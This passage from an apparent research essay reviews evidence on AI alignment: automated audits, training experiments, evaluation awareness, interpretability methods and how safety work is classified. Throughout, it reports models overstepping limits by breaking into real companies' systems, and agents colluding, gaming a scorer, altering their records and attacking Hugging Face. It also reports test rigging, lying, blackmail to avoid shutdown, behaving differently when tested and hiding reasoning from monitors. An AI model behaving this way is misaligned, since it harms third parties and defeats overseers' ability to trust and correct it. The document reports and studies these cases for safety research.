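The index also measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If the 26% took no time and the rest went at the old pace, research would speed up by a factor of 1/0.74, or about 1.35. If a further 64% went twice as fast, the factor would be about 2.4. Most of the gain may therefore come from work that people and AI do together. Anthropic's staff likewise told METR that the speed-up came mainly from AI assistance, not from AI working alone, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

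The 26% covers safety and capability research together, so it can't show which side is gaining. Suppose that, at the old pace, alignment research needs six more years and a dangerously capable system is four years away. If AI doubles the speed of both, alignment takes three years and the dangerous system arrives in two. It still comes first. In general, if safety research needs S years and capability research C years, and AI speeds them up by factors s and c, safety research finishes first only if

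s/c > S/C.

In this example, AI would have to speed up safety research more than 1.5 times as much as capability research.

Chan and colleagues suspect that the ratio will go the other way, because safety is harder to measure, especially if models hide their misbehaviour. Wen and colleagues argue that cheap automated labour should help alignment a lot, because the field has more good ideas than people to test them. If capability research were short of chips instead of people, the same labour would help it less. But METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in compute, data or algorithms that would stop capability progress at Anthropic over the next twelve months, though it wasn't confident of this. Alignment experiments also need chips. In a sample week in July, safety used about 12% of the computing power that went to AI-driven research.

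AI will probably speed up the measurable parts of alignment research about as much as it speeds up capability research. The parts without clear answers are likely to lag, and they include most of what Hubinger considers hard. Even equal acceleration would be a problem, because governments and human overseers don't speed up with the research. Leike himself warns that faster progress in capabilities may leave little time to work out how to align a superintelligence. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track how quickly automation advances in safety research compared with capability research, starting with separate evaluations and staff surveys for each.

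## What the training and testing of current models shows

Leike is optimistic largely because recent models behave well, but good behaviour is much harder to establish than ability. A single proof is enough to show that a model can prove a theorem, while even a million tests without deception would not rule out deception in the next one.

### Showing that something will never happen

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (July 2026), Navaie traces the difficulty to two differences between safety research and other AI research. Capability researchers have to show that a system can do something, whereas safety researchers have to show that it won't do something, even when people or circumstances push it to. Capability researchers also mostly report averages, which can hide a rare disaster. When a system scores 99.9%, anyone judging its safety still has to examine the other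 0.1%.

Navaie concludes that no finite set of tests can establish that a general-purpose system is safe, because there is no limit to the situations it may face. Testing is still worthwhile, just as clinical trials make claims about drugs much more reliable even though they can't cover every patient. But outsiders check clinical trials and seldom check safety research. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that nine discussed their own limitations, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Only one person classified the papers, and the sample is so small that the true share citing such checks could be as high as 28%.

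Outside checks are becoming more common at the largest companies. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR. Another of the four, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months to examine whether training has given models reasons to work against their developers. Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes this in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but notes that it falls short of an earlier pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators the same access as employees. Most knowledge of how leading models behave still comes from the companies that built them.

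### What automated audits found in 2025

Leike considers automated auditing the best overall measure of alignment so far, though a very imperfect one. In an audit, one model, the auditor, is given a scenario, for example that the model under test is a shopping assistant on the dark web, or that it will be shut down unless it harms people. The auditor acts out the scenario and tries to make the model under test misbehave. A third model, the judge, then reads the exchange and scores it.

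The auditor can adapt to what the model does, so it can find failures that a fixed list of questions would miss. OpenAI uses auditors in a similar way. *How we measure alignment*, which it published in December 2026, reports that these auditors have caught models using other people's credentials to finish a task, and inventing records to replace lost ones without telling the user.

Early in 2025, the signs were bad enough that Leike wrote a worried memo to his colleagues. Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept rigging the tests meant to check its code, and OpenAI's o3 often lied. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 deceived at record rates, and Anthropic fixed most but not all of this before releasing the model in May. Audit results then improved quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September, scored much better than Opus 4, and Opus 4.5, from November, scored better still. *Alignment is not solved* puts OpenAI's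 GPT-5.2 level with Opus 4.5.

Developers were using far more reinforcement learning over the same period, and some researchers had expected this to produce deceptive models with goals of their own. The audits are good evidence that developers could limit ordinary misbehaviour while scaling up reinforcement learning. They are weaker evidence about rare failures, because auditors can only report behaviour that their test scenarios trigger.

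### Teaching a model why

The audits show that models improved in 2025, and experiments by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, help explain how. Anthropic had earlier found that models from several companies would sometimes do serious harm in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that Claude 4 did this because its safety training consisted almost entirely of chats, so it had not learned how to behave when working alone with tools. It therefore treated the dilemma as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AIs in such stories tend to. Consistent with this explanation, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

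The researchers then trained copies of Sonnet 4 on different material and measured how often each copy misbehaved in three kinds of dilemma (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime). They counted the material in tokens, the word pieces that a model reads.

| Extra training material | Tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of a model behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
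| Similar examples in which the model also reasons about its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of examples with reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Good advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Examples of the right action helped only a little, while examples that included good reasons helped a great deal. The last row is the most encouraging because training on the advice data improved the model's behavior in a rather different situation, using a small fraction of the data. In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the model only discusses it, but in the test the model has to act in the dilemma itself.

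Training models directly on dilemmas similar to those in the test lowered their rate of misbehaviour on the test but made no difference on broader audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider this risky because it removes a warning sign while leaving most of the problem in place. Leike notes that misbehaviour in these dilemmas fell to essentially zero with Sonnet 4.5 and has stayed there. But Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas much like those in the test, and its score did not reflect a broad improvement. Opus 4.5 also scored about zero, but it had improved broadly and misbehaved far less often than Sonnet 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

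A second method was to train the model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act, and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the material did not target blackmail. The benefit survived a later round of reinforcement learning, but this was a fairly weak test because the researchers chose tasks about avoiding harm, which were likely to help anyway. They don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. The models also gave different answers about what "Claude" believes and what they themselves believe, so they had not fully taken on the character.

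Results from OpenAI are mixed. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that a little training on traits such as truthfulness and humility improved a model on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks. Training on health conversations alone also reduced cheating and deception elsewhere. But in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, training on documents about AIs had little lasting effect. Documents about badly behaved AIs made a model behave worse in similar settings, but this effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. On more realistic tests, it hardly mattered whether the documents described good or bad AIs. Anthropic's success with documents may therefore depend on details of its own training, as Kutasov and colleagues warn.

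### Models that notice the test

A model may also do well in an audit because it detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. Detecting the test is called evaluation awareness. Sonnet 4.5 is again the clearest case. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the model's rate of misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests fell to 0%, mostly because it had become good at recognising them and choosing the most ethical action. When researchers partly suppressed this recognition inside the model, the rate rose to about 8%.

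Suppose a model misbehaves in 8% of the situations it takes to be real and in none of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 90% of tests, an audit will report a rate of 0.8%, a tenth of the true figure. If the next version scores 0.4%, auditors can't tell from the score alone whether it is half as likely to misbehave or just recognises 95% of tests.

Leike thinks evaluation awareness accounts for only a small part of Anthropic's progress. During work on Opus 4.5, his colleagues found and removed training data that was making the model much more aware of tests. The final model was less aware and less misaligned. This result is hard to explain if awareness was producing the good scores, but it is one case and doesn't settle the matter for other companies' models.

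Tests can also overstate how often a model misbehaves. OpenAI studied models that often reason about how a test will judge them, and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Part of the gap seems to come from what a model thinks the test is for. For instance, it might continue despite a warning because it assumes that the test rewards persistence. Models that scored better on the test still tended to behave better in real use. Test scores therefore seem useful for ranking models, but much less reliable for estimating how often a model will actually misbehave, which is the rate a safety guarantee depends on.

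More capable models are better at spotting an invented email or a suspiciously convenient obstacle, so a test scenario that fools one generation may not fool the next. Developers can make tests more realistic, but a model that has spent most of its training in simulations and can't tell a good one from the real world may mistake the real world for a simulation.

### Models that took the real world for a test

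In 2026, Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises. In each exercise, the model was told to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. It was also told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

The worst incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model then entered a security company's database. It kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, despite strong evidence that they were real. When researchers showed the same evidence piece by piece to fresh copies of the model, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The researchers also replayed the incident with clearer signs that the surroundings were real.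 The model then acknowledged more often that it might do real harm, but it carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, because the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue the task.

The other models failed differently. Claude Opus 4.7 knew it was attacking a real company, whose name was very similar to the fictional target's, but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When researchers asked whether it had permission, it said yes 75% of the time, but when they then asked who had given permission, it always conceded that its actions were not permitted. In replays, it acted against the company about 69% of the time. This fell to 23% after a notice forbidding access, and to zero after a direct instruction to stay out. So it usually respected the limits it saw but rarely looked for them. An early version of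 Opus 4.6 tried eight times to give up on a task it could not complete, but a fault in the test software kept it going.

An unreleased research model stopped its attack as soon as it identified the target as real, but it stopped in only about one in eighteen replays from the same point.

Anthropic had switched off its usual safeguards for these exercises. It found no model that hid its actions, worked with other agents or pursued a goal beyond the assigned task. It later searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. But its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real.

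Anthropic has since added such an exercise. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The absolute figures are hard to interpret, because the auditor tries to provoke misbehaviour and the newer models did harm only after concluding, correctly, that the situation was simulated. The difference between the models is more informative, and suggests that Anthropic reduced the problem considerably within months but did not eliminate it.

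### Twelve hundred agents and a scorer

The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was larger. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and Redwood Research found when they investigated it. In July, OpenAI was testing agents on hacking tasks, each in its own isolated environment. One agent concluded that it couldn't solve its task legitimately and set up a message board that the other agents could reach. About 1,200 agents used the board over the next week.

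Within four hours, the agents had found a way to cheat on all the tasks. They then wrongly concluded that the automatic scorer might reject answers that came from obvious cheating, so they spent days working together to make the cheating look legitimate. Some tried to alter the records of their actions. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, most often to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it.

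The motive was very narrow compared with the damage. The investigators only rarely saw agents that seemed to want to deceive people, but altering records to fool a scorer also makes it harder for people to find out what happened. The incident also shows how failures can spread. Once the isolation between agents failed, one agent's idea reached hundreds of others within hours. A risk estimate that treated them as 1,200 independent systems would have been far too low.

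The investigators worked within a limited scope agreed with OpenAI. They saw about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from one week, and did not assess OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI has said that agents had been using such message boards since May and that the intrusion into its own systems continued after that week. Most of the activity came from an unreleased model that the investigators describe as highly persistent.

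### How cheating gets into a model

Anthropic suspects that flawed training tasks are a large part of why models go to such lengths for a score. Some tasks are impossible to solve honestly, and others give full marks for cheating, so reinforcement learning strengthens the habit of looking for workarounds. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring the company was producing training tasks faster than it could vet them. It stopped all changes for about a month and flagged problems in more than 10% of its training environments.

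To test its suspicion, Anthropic trained a version of Claude on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident, this version carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary Claude models ever did. The experiment shows that flawed tasks can cause this kind of behaviour, but not that they caused the real incidents, and Anthropic found no single root cause for the behaviour of Mythos 5.

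It is harder to predict how far such habits will spread. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* compares Anthropic's cheating model with one that Owain Evans and colleagues trained in 2025 to write insecure code. The insecure-code model became malicious in general, recommending theft to people who wanted money and naming Hitler as its favourite historical figure. The cheating model, by contrast, behaved normally away from graded tasks. It refused to help with terrorism unless researchers told it that a grader would score the answer.

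Good habits may generalise just as unpredictably. Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, judged in December 2026 that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts (Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*). His judgement and the results of Kutasov and colleagues can both be right, though they seem to conflict. Their dilemmas involved an obviously wrong act, such as blackmail. In the break-ins, the model had an approved task, a string of obstacles and doubts about whether anything was real. By May 2026, Anthropic had used its improved methods on every model released since Opus 4.5, but these methods did not prevent the break-ins.

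More relevant training might have reduced biased reasoning in Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anthropic had trained two versions of the model, one with and one without a few early tasks that rewarded it for accepting that a job couldn't be done and not trying to get round the obstacle. Employees found the version without them much more usable, and its slightly worse alignment scores were within the normal variation between training runs, so Anthropic released it. The company later trained another version on a broader set of such tasks. That version averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now regards leaving the tasks out as a mistake.

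Anthropic had the beginnings of a remedy, which supports the view that such faults can be fixed. But its tests couldn't show how much difference the remedy made, and it chose a visible benefit for users over a small, uncertain safety benefit.

### Penalties that hide the problem

Penalising a model for disclosing misbehaviour in its reasoning can teach it to conceal the misbehaviour instead of stopping it. If training penalises a model for writing that it will take a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by taking it without mentioning it. Anyone judging the training by the model's reasoning would see the same improvement in both cases.

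Anthropic tries hard to avoid training on a model's written reasoning, because this could teach the model to hide what it is thinking. It found that it had done so by accident in a fraction of its runs, and added technical measures to make this less likely. These accidents matter because much of the other evidence depends on models writing down what they are doing. The investigators at OpenAI, for example, worked out the agents' motives by reading their reasoning. Even reasoning that looks honest can mislead a monitor, as when one of Anthropic's missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's repeated statements that nothing was real.

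### Systems more capable than today's

Models have not so far behaved steadily worse as they have become more capable. Mythos 5.1 was the most capable model in Anthropic's comparison and had the lowest average score for biased reasoning. In a test of whether models would try to break out of a restricted environment, Mythos 5 tried in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. At current levels of capability, then, a model's behaviour depends heavily on how developers train it, and more effort on safety can produce large improvements quickly.

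The best training in the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues cut misbehaviour about twentyfold in one family of dilemmas. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Transformer, thinks companies need to make AI systems "millions of times safer" to reduce the risk to the level people accept from nuclear reactors. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that a method that works well in experiments may still leave the risk of catastrophe far above an acceptable level.

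It is also unclear whether the methods will keep working, since they rely on people understanding what a model did. Leike expects that once people can't follow a model's actions, improving its alignment will feel like raising the score on a test they can't look at and don't fully trust. Anthropic adds that future models' actions may become too sophisticated to simulate realistically. Even good scores on audits of today's models therefore provide little evidence about superintelligence.

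Reading a model's reasoning is already becoming less useful. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If the trend continues, investigators of a future break-in may be able to see what the model did without any record of why it did it.

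The break-ins are firmer evidence than the audits in one respect, because a single failure proves that failure is possible. They provide little evidence about Hubinger's main fear, an agent that hides its own long-term goals, because the models were pursuing scores and assigned tasks. But they show that serious harm doesn't require such goals. A more capable system that was just as reckless could do much more damage before anyone stopped it, and would face more situations that nobody had thought to test.

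OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki considers this the fundamental challenge of alignment. In an essay quoted in Reece's *Alignment and distrust* (2026), he argues that smarter machines will work with higher-level concepts and in settings less and less like their training, where the values they learned may not carry over. Anthropic's Dario Amodei expects trouble particularly when AI systems go from being less powerful than humans to more powerful, because many more actions then become possible, including ways of hiding what they do. Researchers have so far tested only models that are less powerful than humans.

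## What interpretability can contribute to control

Two models can behave perfectly in tests and produce identical transcripts even if one has learned to do what its developers intend and the other has learned to behave well whenever it might be under test. The models must still differ internally, because they would act differently in some situation nobody has tried. Interpretability could in principle find that difference before the situation arises.

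Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, compares looking for deceit in a model's behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists, which can yield some information but not enough to rely on. Hubinger, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, suggests that internal evidence may hold up better as models improve, because a more capable model can act aligned more convincingly but may not be any better at keeping the act out of its thoughts. This seems plausible as long as developers don't penalise models for what interpretability tools find, since that could hide the problem, as penalising written reasoning can.

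### Three methods on one question

To answer "Austin" when asked "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model probably has to work out that the state is Texas, a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer. As the model processes the question, each of its calculating units, or neurons, produces a number called its activation. Real models have a great many neurons, but three are enough to show how the methods work.

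A probe tests whether the activations contain a particular piece of information. Researchers average the activations for sentences that involve Texas, and separately for sentences that don't. Say the averages are (0.8, 0, 0.4) with Texas and (0.2, 0, 0) without. The difference, (0.6, 0, 0.4), is the "Texas" direction. To score new activations, researchers multiply them by the direction, neuron by neuron, and add up the results. The two averages score 0.64 and 0.12, so the cutoff is the halfway point, 0.38. If the Dallas question produces (0.7, 0.5, 0.4), it scores 0.58, which is above the cutoff, so the probe classifies it as Texas.

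*God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* calls probing the "dumbest possible technique", but a probe uses little enough compute to run all the time. Its main weakness is that it finds only what researchers thought to look for, and they need labelled examples to build it. They can easily collect sentences about Texas, but examples of a capable model sincerely trying to deceive people are hard to get. A high score also doesn't show that the model uses the information, and the probe may have picked up something that tends to accompany Texas, such as cowboys.

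Sparse autoencoders can find concepts that nobody listed in advance. Researchers developed them for language models because a model seems to hold more concepts than it has neurons, by using combinations of neurons. This is known as superposition. In the small example, neurons 1 and 2 together might mean "Texas", and neurons 1 and 3 together "capital". Activations of (2, 1, 1) look like a jumble, but they are just the sum of (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of such combinations, called features, and rewrites any activations h as a sum of a few of them. Its training minimises

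‖h − Σ aᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ |aᵢ|,

where dᵢ is a feature in the dictionary, aᵢ is how much of it the sum uses, and λ sets the penalty for using a lot. The first part rewards an accurate copy and the second rewards a short list. Researchers then name each feature by looking at the text that activates it, usually with help from another AI.

Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet this way, including one for genres of music that express discontent. Amodei thinks even a small model may hold a billion concepts, in which case 30 million is about 3% of them. Autoencoders with different dictionaries could also report different concepts for the same activations. For example, the activations (2, 1, 1) are also twice neuron 1 plus neurons 2 and 3 together. *God Help Us* reports that different teams got different maps of the same model. A feature that researchers had labelled "God" might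 respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text. Feature maps generally failed to beat simpler methods at practical jobs such as lie detection.

Circuit tracing attempts to show how the model gets from Dallas to Austin, which neither of the previous methods does. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses it to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers record which features are active, estimate how much each contributes to later ones, and drop the weak links. For the Dallas question, "Dallas" activates "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin". Researchers can check the trace by replacing "Texas" with "California" inside the model. If the answer changes to Sacramento, the model was using that step.

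Tracing can also reveal things nobody expected. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* describes how Anthropic's researchers asked Claude to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". They expected it to choose a rhyme only at the end of the second line, but it had chosen "rabbit" before the line began. However, a trace explains only one answer, so a clean trace for the Dallas example is no evidence of what the model would do with a stolen password. When Amodei wrote, researchers had found a small number of circuits by hand and expected a model to contain millions.

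### Internal evidence in safety audits

Anthropic already uses interpretability methods to estimate how far evaluation awareness distorts its audits. Researchers can find a direction in the model's activations that represents "this is a test", subtract it during an audit, and measure how much worse the model behaves. *Alignment is not solved* reports that the company used internal methods to make such estimates in the period leading up to Opus 4.5. Leike argues, partly from these estimates, that awareness explains little of the improvement in 2025. The estimates could be too low if researchers suppress the awareness only partly, or too high if the same direction also carries something like general caution.

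A newer method describes activations in ordinary text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to write the description and another to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Both copies score better when the rebuilt activations are closer to the originals, so a description that leaves out too much scores poorly. The method recovers 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

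When the researchers repeated the couplet experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, the description at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and used the difference to adjust the model's activations. The model then ended its line with "mouse" or "house" only about half the time.

Before Anthropic released Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't write that it did. They mentioned testing more often for test transcripts than for real use, and less often after researchers made a test more realistic. Accurate descriptions would be expected to show this pattern, but nobody can check them directly against what the model believes. They also contain made-up details. For a text about a dynasty, for example, the description may name a king the text never mentions.

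The method therefore seems best for producing hypotheses that researchers can check in other ways. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies.

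### Are single neurons readable after all?

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding, which is why researchers turned to features. Several results from 2026 suggest that they gave up on neurons too early. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that tracing a circuit with neurons takes no more units than tracing it with features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. In a version of the Dallas task, they found small groups of neurons that mapped a city to its state, and they could change the model's answer by adjusting those neurons.

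Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, went further in October. He had helped to popularise the view that neurons mix unrelated concepts, but now thinks researchers misread the evidence. The classic example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata concluded that it detects V-shapes. *I Can See Everything*, his preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, suggests that about 90% of neurons have one main function if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In November, Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability* reported separately that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

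In 2023, Cammarata's tools could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. *I Can See Everything* points out that this figure isn't comparable with the later figure of 90%. In a fairer comparison, using the same model, Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. That is still a large improvement, though part of it may come from a looser standard. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too generously, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*.

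Nanda's more important objection is that knowing what each neuron does may not reveal what the neurons do together. A neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires alongside one for socks. The unexplained neurons matter too, because 3% of a million is 30,000. The new results make the parts of a model much easier to understand, but a safety case depends on how those parts combine.

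### Amodei's aim for 2027

In 2025, Amodei set Anthropic the goal that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He hoped eventually for an "MRI for AI", a scan that would reveal a model's tendencies to lie or seek power and the weaknesses in its safeguards. He would bet strongly on such a scan arriving within five to ten years (2030 to 2035). But he also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, so by his estimates the scan would probably come too late.

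Researchers have made progress towards the goal. In one exercise, Anthropic deliberately gave a model a fault and asked several teams to find it. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate another deliberately misaligned model. Agents with access to the written descriptions were better at finding the cause, even without seeing the training data.

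But researchers can't tell whether they have detected "most" of a real model's problems, because nobody knows how many it has. They know the total only when they have planted the faults themselves. The break-ins of 2026 suggest that the goal is still some way off, because Anthropic already had many of these tools and its pre-release audits still missed how reckless its models could be.

### Many aims that fit the same evidence

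In 2024 the philosopher Marcus Arvan called interpretability and alignment "fool's errands", arguing that any finite body of evidence is consistent with infinitely many aims. A model that has always behaved well may have learned to do what people intend, or to do so only until a certain date or until it has the power to resist them. These aims would all produce the same behaviour until the condition is met. Measurements of a model's internals are also finite, so Arvan's argument applies to them too.

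Suppose ten yes-or-no facts describe every situation a model can face, which makes 1,024 situations. If developers test 1,000 of them and the model behaves well every time, it could still behave well or badly in each of the other 24. The test results therefore fit 2²⁴, or about 17 million, patterns of behaviour, only one of which is good in every situation.

The logic is sound, but it applies to everything people learn from experience. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the same point about emeralds in the 1950s. Every emerald examined so far is green, but it is also "grue", meaning green if examined before some future date and otherwise blue. Yet nobody expects emeralds examined after that date to be blue. If all 17 million patterns were equally likely, people could learn nothing from experience, because each untested situation would still have a 50% chance of failure after a thousand successes.

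Scientists address this by giving less weight to hypotheses with arbitrary exceptions, and by running experiments on which the serious rivals disagree. For example, "cats and cars" and "V-shapes" both fitted the original pictures for Cammarata's neuron, but the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and not to a snail's shell, which favours "V-shapes". Scientists also look for mechanisms, and this is where interpretability helps most. A model that will turn harmful on a certain date needs a mechanism that represents the date and connects it to the model's actions. No behavioural test before that date would reveal the mechanism, but examining the model might, unless somebody had hidden it as securely as a cryptographic key.

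Part of Arvan's argument holds despite this reply. Unlike an emerald, which has nothing to gain by turning blue later, a model with aims of its own could gain a great deal by behaving well until it was safe to stop. Hubinger gives reasons why training might produce such a model, so the possibility is not an arbitrary exception. He also suggests that a weak misaligned model tends to act like an AI in fiction, for example by resorting to blackmail, while a more capable one may act as it thinks a real superintelligence would and hide its aims much better. If so, researchers could learn little about the capable model by studying the weak one.

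Evidence can make it more or less likely that a model is aligned, even if it never proves it, so Arvan goes too far when he concludes that controlling misaligned models is the best people can hope for. But he gives people a good reason to keep the ability to correct a model, however good its interpretability results are.

### Full understanding or useful tools

Researchers disagree about how much understanding to aim for. *The Beauty of Something Grown* describes how full understanding would let developers turn down the parts of a model that produce cheating, explain any strange behaviour, and watch for deception while the model was in use. Full understanding would also be the best way to show that a model contains nothing dangerous, since partial understanding can always miss something. Cammarata thinks a whole network may be easier to understand than selected parts, because each explained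 neuron narrows down what its neighbours could be doing. His colleagues in the field have been less hopeful. Chris Olah, who founded much of the field, has said that a large fraction of neural networks may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

Two leading interpretability teams have adopted more modest goals. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, Google DeepMind's team said it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that directly affect safety, and would measure its progress on test tasks. Anthropic's team followed, with Lindsey writing in December 2026 that it had historically focused mainly on understanding models fully but now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team concentrates on catching misalignment that models don't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, and also does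 basic research on how models think and generalise.

An incomplete interpretability tool can still be useful. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is hiding bad aims, and a scan catches 80% of such models while wrongly flagging 5% of good ones. If the scan finds nothing, the chance of hidden aims falls to about 2.3%. If it flags the model, the chance rises to 64%, which would be reason enough to delay a release. The scan is especially valuable if it fails in different cases from behavioural tests, because a probe may still detect hidden aims in a model that has learned to fool an auditor.

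The 80% would have to come from tests on models with planted faults, and a scan may do worse on faults that arise naturally. Developers can reduce this problem by planting many kinds of fault, including some that behavioural tests can't detect, as Hubinger recommends. They can also let outsiders examine their models. Under a November agreement, Goodfire will place interpretability researchers inside OpenAI to analyse its models, mainly to monitor and debug training runs, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

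For the next few years, imperfect detection seems a better goal than full understanding, because developers need to know now whether their models are hiding something and can use an imperfect detector immediately. But a detector that catches 80% of today's hidden faults offers no assurance about a system with new ways of hiding them. Some researchers therefore need to keep working on full understanding, which looks less hopeless than it did in 2025 because of the results on single neurons.

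## Where capability research ends and safety research begins

People usually count interpretability as safety research, but work such as Goodfire's debugging of OpenAI's training runs is harder to classify. Catching a fault early in a training run may prevent a misaligned model, and it may also save OpenAI a few weeks and leave it with a more capable model. Whether this work counts as safety or capability research depends on how those terms are defined, and so does every figure for how a company divides its effort. The definitions matter even more for a rule that limits capability research, because companies would have a strong reason to call that research something else.

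### Work that serves both ends

The best-known hard case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a kind of post-training in which people choose the answers they prefer. Paul Christiano helped invent it to get models to do what people want. According to Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, it was also a key technique that made ChatGPT possible. Getting useful work out of a base model takes some skill, but after RLHF anyone could ask a question and get an answer. RLHF may not have added any new facts, but it let people do far more with the model, and ChatGPT's success drew a lot of money into the industry. How much of this to blame on RLHF depends on how soon somebody would have made chatbots useful another way, which nobody can measure.

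Interpretability could also advance both safety and capability, though it is unclear whether it has sped up training much so far. While trying to fix an odd behaviour, Anthropic's researchers traced Claude's unexpected replies in Russian to faulty training data. The same method might find data that makes a model worse at mathematics.

A test for a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer systems, adds nothing to what a model can do as long as people use it only as a test. But if a computer can score the answers, a developer can use the same tasks for reinforcement learning, and the model will get better at hacking. Whether the test counts as safety or capability research therefore depends on how people use it. Company records may not show the difference. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a proposal for how companies should report their use of compute,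 put evaluations under "internal inference", meaning a company's own use of its models. That category also includes coding agents and the practice attempts that models make during reinforcement learning, so someone has to go through it and separate safety from capability.

Defences against misuse, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with a weapon, are easier to tell apart from capability research because they make a model do less. But they may not belong with control research either, because a filter limits what users can do with a model but does little to help people correct or stop it. Most of the compute used for these defences goes into running the filters, which isn't research. Dean and Larsen sensibly give them a separate category. A company that included them in its safety research could report a large effort while doing almost nothing about loss of control.

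### Intention, effect and relative effect

Research is easiest to sort by what the researchers intend. Intentions affect results, since a team that wants to understand deception will make many small choices that a team chasing benchmark scores would not. But results can depart far from intentions, as they did with RLHF, and a company can describe its intentions however suits it.

People who worry about AI safety sometimes discuss how AI might become more capable, and assume this does no harm because capability researchers must have had the same ideas already. Cameron D. (2026) disagrees in *Your speculations about capabilities are not automatically safe*, arguing that some questions have so many interlocking parts and plausible approaches that even experts are unlikely to have explored them all, so an outsider may contribute something new. This is a fair objection to assuming that such ideas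 never matter, though it doesn't show that they often do.

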